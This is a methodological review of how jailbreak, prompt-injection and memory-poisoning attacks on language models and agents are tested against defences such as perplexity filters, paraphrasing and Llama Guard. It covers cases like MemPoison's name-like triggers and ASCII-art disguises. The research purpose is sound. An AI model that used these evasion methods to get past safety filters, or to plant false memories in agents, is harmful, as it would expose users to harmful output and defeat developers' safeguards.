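MELON shows that the attacker's knowledge of the defence matters. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% with a full description. The description also seems to have changed how the attack worked, because the search found a strategy designed around the check instead of happening upon texts that passed it.

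### Forming a hypothesis first

An adaptive attack is more informative if the researcher first predicts why the defence will fail. For each of the thirteen defences they studied, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code, wrote down possible weaknesses, tested them in small experiments and only then built the final attack. If the researcher predicts that an attack can work without a particular property, trying an attack that lacks it tests the prediction directly. If a long search finds a working attack without any such prediction, the researcher learns only that the defence can fail.

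One of the defences detected adversarial pictures by adding random noise and checking how much the classifier's scores changed. Its designers assumed that noise would change the scores more for adversarial pictures than for ordinary ones, and reported that the defence detected 71.4% of the adversarial pictures.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the detector's measure was the sum of two parts, one that is large when noise often changes the classifier's answer and one that is large when the classifier is unusually confident. Some standard attacks stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, so noise easily changes its answer on the resulting picture. Others push the classifier towards extreme confidence. The detector could catch both kinds of attack, but the team saw no reason why an adversarial picture had to have either property.

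The team tested the detector by altering pictures until the classifier's scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and one version of the detector caught only 17% of the pictures. When the team also made the match hold up under noise, the detector caught none. The instability and extreme confidence that the original detector measured were therefore real by-products of the standard attacks, but an attacker didn't need them to succeed.

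### Extra computation as a measure

How much computation it takes to get an attack working again after a defence can help show what the attack depends on. If a short search is enough, the property that the defence removed was probably easy to replace. If the search takes far more computation, working versions without the property may be rare, or the search may be bad at finding them.

Many of the defences added little to the work an attacker had to do. The DeepMind team estimate that a highly successful attack on undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10. With in-context examples in place, TAP found its best adapted text after 1,620 queries, the same number as in the static test. With paraphrasing, it needed 1,080, up from 540 in the static test. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries in Nasr and colleagues' search rose from 13 without a defence to 14 with spotlighting and 46 with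 PIGuard.

These medians are easy to misread because they leave out the scenarios in which the search failed. When GPT-5 Mini's prompt repeated the user's request, the median fell from 58 queries to 38, but the success rate also fell, from 75% to 69%. If the defence stopped the attack in some of the scenarios that had taken the most queries to break, leaving those out would lower the median even if the attack became no easier. With spotlighting, the median among successes was 73.5 queries, but more than half of all scenarios were still unbroken after 800. A graph of the success rate against the number of queries would include the failures.

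Query counts also leave out the time people spend studying a defence, and they don't show how much of the gain comes from extra attempts alone. In a separate test on undefended Gemini 2.0, the DeepMind team made small random changes to a weak injection and kept the best version. After 100 queries, the success rate on new examples had risen from 4% to 32%. If they had run this search only with a defence in place, they might have mistaken the improvement for adaptation to the defence. Comparing defended and undefended searches with the same number of queries avoids this mistake.

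### When the search fails

Extra computation doesn't help much if the search is unsuited to the defence. Another defence studied by Tramèr and colleagues kept only the strongest signals in each layer of an image classifier, which made the classifier's output jump suddenly when a picture changed slightly. They first ran a standard gradient-based search for 400 steps, compared with at most 40 in the original tests. The search's measure of progress fluctuated wildly, and it seemed to find adversarial pictures only by chance.

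Around a single picture, the classifier's output had flat stretches separated by abrupt jumps. The first search had failed because the gradient described only the stretch that the picture was on. The new attack therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 nearby versions of the picture at each step. After 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per picture, the classifier's accuracy was zero. A version that also used adversarial training had an accuracy of 0.16%, although the original paper claimed 50%.

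People can also succeed where a search fails. Nasr and colleagues compared their search with a contest that attracted more than 500 participants. The search broke 69% of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while at least one person broke each of them. This comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best participant to attempt all 29 broke 75%. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, even though people found attacks it had missed, so a plateau in one search doesn't rule out stronger attacks.

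The contest is less useful for measuring how much of an attack's effect remains once a defence is added. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% of submissions succeeded without spotlighting and 44% with it. The spotlighting markers are unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the rates probably depended more on who took part in each challenge and how many weak attempts they submitted.

A claim that an attack stays weakened is more convincing if several good searches give similar results. Tramèr and colleagues came close to this when they tested a defence that uses a separate detector for each class of picture. Their improved attacks reduced its accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence was also simple and showed no sign of obstructing the search.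 They thought a much better attack was unlikely, but acknowledged that their evidence was empirical.

Even when an adapted attack remains weaker against a defence, the most obvious part of the defence may not be the reason. ME-Net, for example, hides random parts of each picture and reconstructs them before classification. The best attack on one version reduced its accuracy to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the classifier alone, without the hiding and reconstruction, and still couldn't reduce its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining resistance seems to have come from training the classifier on reconstructed pictures, so an experimenter who credited the reconstruction step would have been wrong about what the attack needed.

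## What surviving a weak defence does and does not prove

Papers that introduce a jailbreak often end with a small table showing how well it works against a perplexity filter, paraphrasing or another simple defence. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, 2026) includes one for an attack whose prompts come from a diffusion language model. On 100 prompts, adding a perplexity filter changed the attack's success rate from 86% to 85% on Llama 3 8B, from 84% to 88% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 96% to 97% on Gemma 3 1B.

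A filter only blocks messages, so it can't have caused the two increases. They are probably due to chance, since a difference of 4 points on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 5 points. The 100 prompts also seem easier than average. On 1,000 prompts from the same collection, with no defence, the attack's success rate was about 9 points lower on each of the three models. The defended rates are therefore comparable only with the undefended rates for the same 100 prompts.

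These results show that the filter stopped few, if any, of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Further evidence is needed to show that the attack is fluent, that it doesn't depend on its exact wording, that it is stronger than rival attacks, or that it threatens deployed systems.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Whether an attack passes a perplexity filter depends on the threshold, and researchers have chosen very different ones. Several teams score text with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) set the threshold at 175.57. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) used 1,000, with GPT-2 as one of four scoring models. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) tried four values from 75 to 200. If GPT-2 gave every token in a text a probability of 1 in 500, the text's perplexity would be 500, so it would pass at a threshold of 1,000 and fail at all the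 others.

Wang and colleagues studied agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks. Some agents save notes from one conversation to use in later ones. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the agent to save a false note, which changes its answers when a trigger phrase appears later. The team's filter scored each note and discarded it if its perplexity was above the threshold. They tested their own attack, MemPoison, and three others, with these success rates:

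| Attack | Threshold 75 | Threshold 100 | Threshold 150 | Threshold 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemPoison | 40% | 66% | 87% | 88% |
| Trigger simply added to the false note | 0% | 19% | 55% | 59% |
| AgentPoison | 0% | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| MINJA | 4% | 8% | 28% | 36% |

MINJA's success rate is nine times as high at a threshold of 200 as at 75. Yet it goes from the best of the three comparison attacks at 75 to the worst at 200, where it is only 3 points behind AgentPoison. AgentPoison succeeds more than a third of the time at 200, although the results at 100 alone might suggest that it can't work without very unlikely text.

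A strict threshold also makes the agent less useful. Under the MemPoison attack, the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 86% to 71% when the threshold was tightened from 200 to 75, because the filter also discarded harmless notes. Readers can't judge from the threshold alone whether anyone would use the filter, so these accuracy figures help.

Jiang and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in their test set, as Jain and colleagues did. This doesn't show how many ordinary messages the filter would block. The threshold also depends on a single request, so adding one oddly worded request to the test set could raise it a lot.

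Li and Liu took their threshold of 1,000 from an earlier paper. At that level the filter let even random characters through. Attacks that used random suffixes succeeded 54.4% of the time without the filter and 52.7% with it. A threshold of 1,000 is also stricter with some scoring models than with others. GCG's success rate fell to 1.0% when Llama 3.2 1B scored the text, but only to 13.9% when GPT-2 did.

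Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the false-alarm rate first. They score a sample of ordinary texts of the kind the filter will check, then set the threshold so that the filter flags a fixed share of them, such as 1%. Two scoring models may need very different thresholds, but both filters will then flag ordinary texts about equally often. The sample has to be fairly large. If a filter flags 10 of 1,000 ordinary texts, the 95% Wilson interval for its true false-alarm rate still runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

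The ordinary texts should also resemble what the system receives. A memory filter should be tuned on harmless notes, and a chatbot's filter on prompts that include code, tables and any languages its users write in. Reporting the attack's success at several false-alarm rates would show whether the result depends on choosing a particular rate.

### Predictable text that nobody would call fluent

Even with a sensible threshold, passing the filter shows only that the text is fairly predictable to the scoring model on average. Jiang and colleagues tested an attack that draws a word of the request as ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters. Its average success rate over five models was 52% without the filter and 50% with it. People wouldn't normally call such a picture fluent, but it probably scored well because repeated characters are easy to predict and the instructions around it were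 in ordinary English.

Passing a perplexity filter is therefore not enough to show that an attack is fluent. A filter that measures perplexity in windows would show whether ordinary text is masking an unlikely passage. People could also try to pick out the attacks from an unlabelled mix of attacks and real user messages. If they can do so easily, the attacks aren't fluent in the usual sense, whatever their perplexity.

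### Surviving paraphrasing because the wording survives

Jiang and colleagues write in their introduction that the ASCII-art attack bypasses all three defences they tested, including paraphrasing. Its average success rate fell from 52% to 39% when GPT-3.5 paraphrased the messages, but the results varied greatly between models:

| Target model | Original attack | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 70% |
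| GPT-4 | 32% | 36% |
| Claude 2 | 52% | 8% |
| Gemini Pro | 76% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 30% |

With 50 requests per rate, the 44-point fall on Claude has a standard error of about 8 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The attack on Claude must have relied heavily on something that paraphrasing changed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing disrupts the arrangement of the characters. The increases on GPT-4 and Llama 2 are small enough to be chance. Averaging the five models hides the fall on Claude, which is the most useful result for diagnosis.

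The table doesn't show what GPT-3.5 did to the pictures. The model may have copied some, damaged others and left others out. Plain requests almost never succeeded, so some of the disguise probably survived in the attacks that still worked. Counting the intact pictures and comparing success rates with and without them would test this.

Retokenization, another defence in the same study, changed more than its name suggests. Users usually can't change a commercial model's tokenizer, and the version Jiang and colleagues used added spaces to the text, which changed the picture as well as the tokens. With this defence, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 rose from 32% to 56%, perhaps because, as they suggest, the spaces produced a new style of lettering. Since the picture and the tokens both changed, this result can't show whether the attack depended on particular tokens.

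MemPoison is an even clearer warning against concluding that an attack doesn't depend on exact wording just because it survives paraphrasing. Wang and colleagues had another model paraphrase both the notes and the later questions. With four different paraphrasing models, MemPoison succeeded between 77% and 89% of the time, while AgentPoison never succeeded.

MemPoison survives paraphrasing largely because the paraphraser doesn't change its trigger, which the attack depends on. Wang and colleagues made the trigger resemble a name because models tend to keep names unchanged when they rewrite a text. The attack succeeded up to 95% of the time with name-like triggers, but only about 68% of the time with other triggers. When the team examined the failures, they found that the agent's memory system had often reworded the trigger.

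To support a claim that wording doesn't matter, the experimenter has to show that the wording changed. One way is to measure how much of the original text remains after paraphrasing, then look separately at the attacks where paraphrasing changed the part thought to make them work. If those attacks still work, that part's exact wording probably wasn't necessary.

### Comparisons with attacks that nobody adapted

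An attack can have the highest success rate under a defence without being especially resistant to it. Huang and colleagues, who developed the NonTextual Target Attack (NTA), compared it with seven other attacks on Llama 3. Adding a perplexity filter did not change the success rates of six of the eight attacks, which ranged from 28% to 97%. These six rank in the same order with or without the filter, so testing them against it adds nothing to the comparison between them.

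Paraphrasing lowered NTA's success rate from 97% to 61%. That was still the highest rate of the eight attacks, and the team describes NTA as strongly robust. But NTA was no more resistant to paraphrasing than GCG, which had a lower success rate both with and without it, because each attack kept 63% of its original rate.

How much computation each attack receives can also affect how the attacks rank. Huang and colleagues stopped every search after 100 steps when they tested the defences. Under that limit, an attack called AdvPrefix succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, compared with 74% on the same model with its developers' default settings. The tests with defences used the 100-step version, so they provide little evidence of how AdvPrefix at full strength would compare with NTA.

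Comparisons are also unfair when a new attack is built to pass a defence and the older ones are not. AgentPoison assumes that an attacker can write directly into an agent's memory, so its triggers didn't need to survive paraphrasing. Its failure in Wang and colleagues' test is good evidence about the original triggers, but a revised version might do better. GCG regained most of its success when Boreiko and colleagues adapted it to their filter, so the failure of an older attack's original strings doesn't show that its method is weaker.

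Li and Liu make a narrower comparison that is easier to defend. They study the model's choice of the first token in its reply, using

gap = highest score of any refusal token − highest score of any agreement token.

The scores are logits, the numbers that a model turns into probabilities. A large positive gap means the model strongly favours a refusal. Li and Liu search for suffixes that reduce this gap. They use tokens to which the model already assigns fairly high probability, which tends to produce more natural text than GCG does.

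They report a median suffix perplexity of 23 for their method and 29,885 for GCG. These figures match the medians of only five of their suffixes and three of GCG's, all scored with Qwen models. Some of their other suffixes had perplexities of around 720 and 3,086. The results support their claim that most of their suffixes are far more predictable than GCG's, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

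They then tested the attacks on 520 harmful requests and 13 models. Each method had eight suffixes per model family, and an attempt counted as a success if any of the eight worked. All three methods also added a short phrase to make the model begin as though it had agreed. The average success rates were:

| Suffixes | No defence | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |
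| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Li and Liu's method | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% |

The filter cut GCG's success rate to 1.0%, but random characters with a similar opening phrase succeeded more than half the time. An attacker who learned about the filter could stop using the GCG suffixes, so the 1.0% applies to those particular strings and is a poor estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

Without a defence, the lead of Li and Liu's method also depends on the number of attempts. With one suffix each, all three methods averaged about 31%. With eight, Li and Liu's method moved ahead because its suffixes tended to fail on different requests. Li and Liu point out that their eight suffixes came from two search methods and several selection rules, while the GCG suffixes differed only in their random starting points. A more varied set of GCG suffixes might have narrowed the gap.

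To show that one attack is stronger than another, researchers should therefore make a serious effort to adapt each one to the defence, then compare them using the same number of attempts and similar computation.

### Defences that judge meaning

Li and Liu used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise harmful content, to check the target model's answers. It reduced the success of all three methods by roughly 50 to 60 points, and blocked a similar share of answers whichever kind of suffix had produced them. They conclude that low perplexity gives an attack no advantage against a defence that judges the meaning of the answer.

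Their method still did best against the defence. They attribute this to the variety of its suffixes, which also helped when there was no defence. With the defence, its lead over GCG fell from 12 percentage points to 9, but the ratio of its success rate to GCG's rose from 1.2 to 2. Either comparison alone would mislead, so it is better to report the success rates themselves.

Many attack papers don't test this kind of defence. Dumitrescu and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, SmoothLLM and a method that edits the model's parameters, and describe these as covering the standard types of defence. None of the three is designed to block an answer because its content is harmful.

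But Dumitrescu and colleagues did use a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, to judge whether the attacks had succeeded. If a developer had used the same classifier with the same settings to block harmful answers, it would have stopped every attack they counted as a success. Their success rates therefore apply only to systems without that check. Adding it wouldn't have made a system safe, because the classifier must miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones. A fair test of an output filter needs a different judge, preferably with people checking a sample of its decisions.

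### From a results table to a deployed system

To support a claim about a deployed system, researchers need to test that system or a close copy. If an attack survives a perplexity filter that the developer doesn't use, that is little evidence that it would work on the product. A developer may check the request, the answer or both, and may also suspend an account after repeated attempts. Many developers describe some of their safeguards in a system card, a document published with a new model, which researchers can use to choose defences that resemble the real ones.

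Passing a perplexity filter was a poor guide to whether an attack would succeed on Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model. Two of the attacks passed such a filter almost unchanged, but Dumitrescu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 52% of 1,000 prompts, while Li and Liu's suffixes succeeded only 5.4% of the time. The opening phrase alone succeeded 4.0% of the time, so the suffixes may have added nothing. The two teams used different requests and judges, so these rates don't give a precise ranking.

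The success rate on Claude also depended on the requests. Dumitrescu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 32% of a second set of 100 requests, and their tests allowed five prompts per request. They also replaced explicit terms with euphemisms, so some answers may have addressed a milder request than the original. These tests are still better evidence of a threat than the results with an added perplexity filter, because they measure attacks on commercial models directly. But their results apply only to the models tested, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones in their families.

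The threat to an agent can depend on which part of the system makes a decision. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers from an agent's notes while separate software decided what to store, and the MemPoison attack succeeded 88% of the time. The team then tested Hermes Agent, a popular open-source agent in which the same model also decides which notes to keep. There the attack succeeded only 12% of the time, and 20% of attempts to plant a false note worked.

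Wang and colleagues think that Claude was better at rejecting harmful information before storing it than at ignoring it afterwards. The two systems may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove this. Other models gave much less protection in Hermes Agent, where MemPoison succeeded 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and every time with three other models. A perplexity-only filter would not have revealed these differences.

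### What an informative report should state

A paper that tests an attack against weak defences should give:

- The perplexity filter's scoring model, its threshold, whether it scores whole texts or windows, and its false-alarm rate on ordinary text.
- The success rates with and without the attack, and with and without the defence, for each target model.
- The number of requests, the number of attempts at each one, and how many messages the defence blocked.
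- Examples of what reached the target model after paraphrasing, and how often the important parts stayed the same.
- The computation given to each rival attack, and any effort to adapt it to the defence.
- The results with at least one defence that judges meaning, scored by a separate judge.
- For any claim about a product, the model version, the test date and the safeguards known to have been active.
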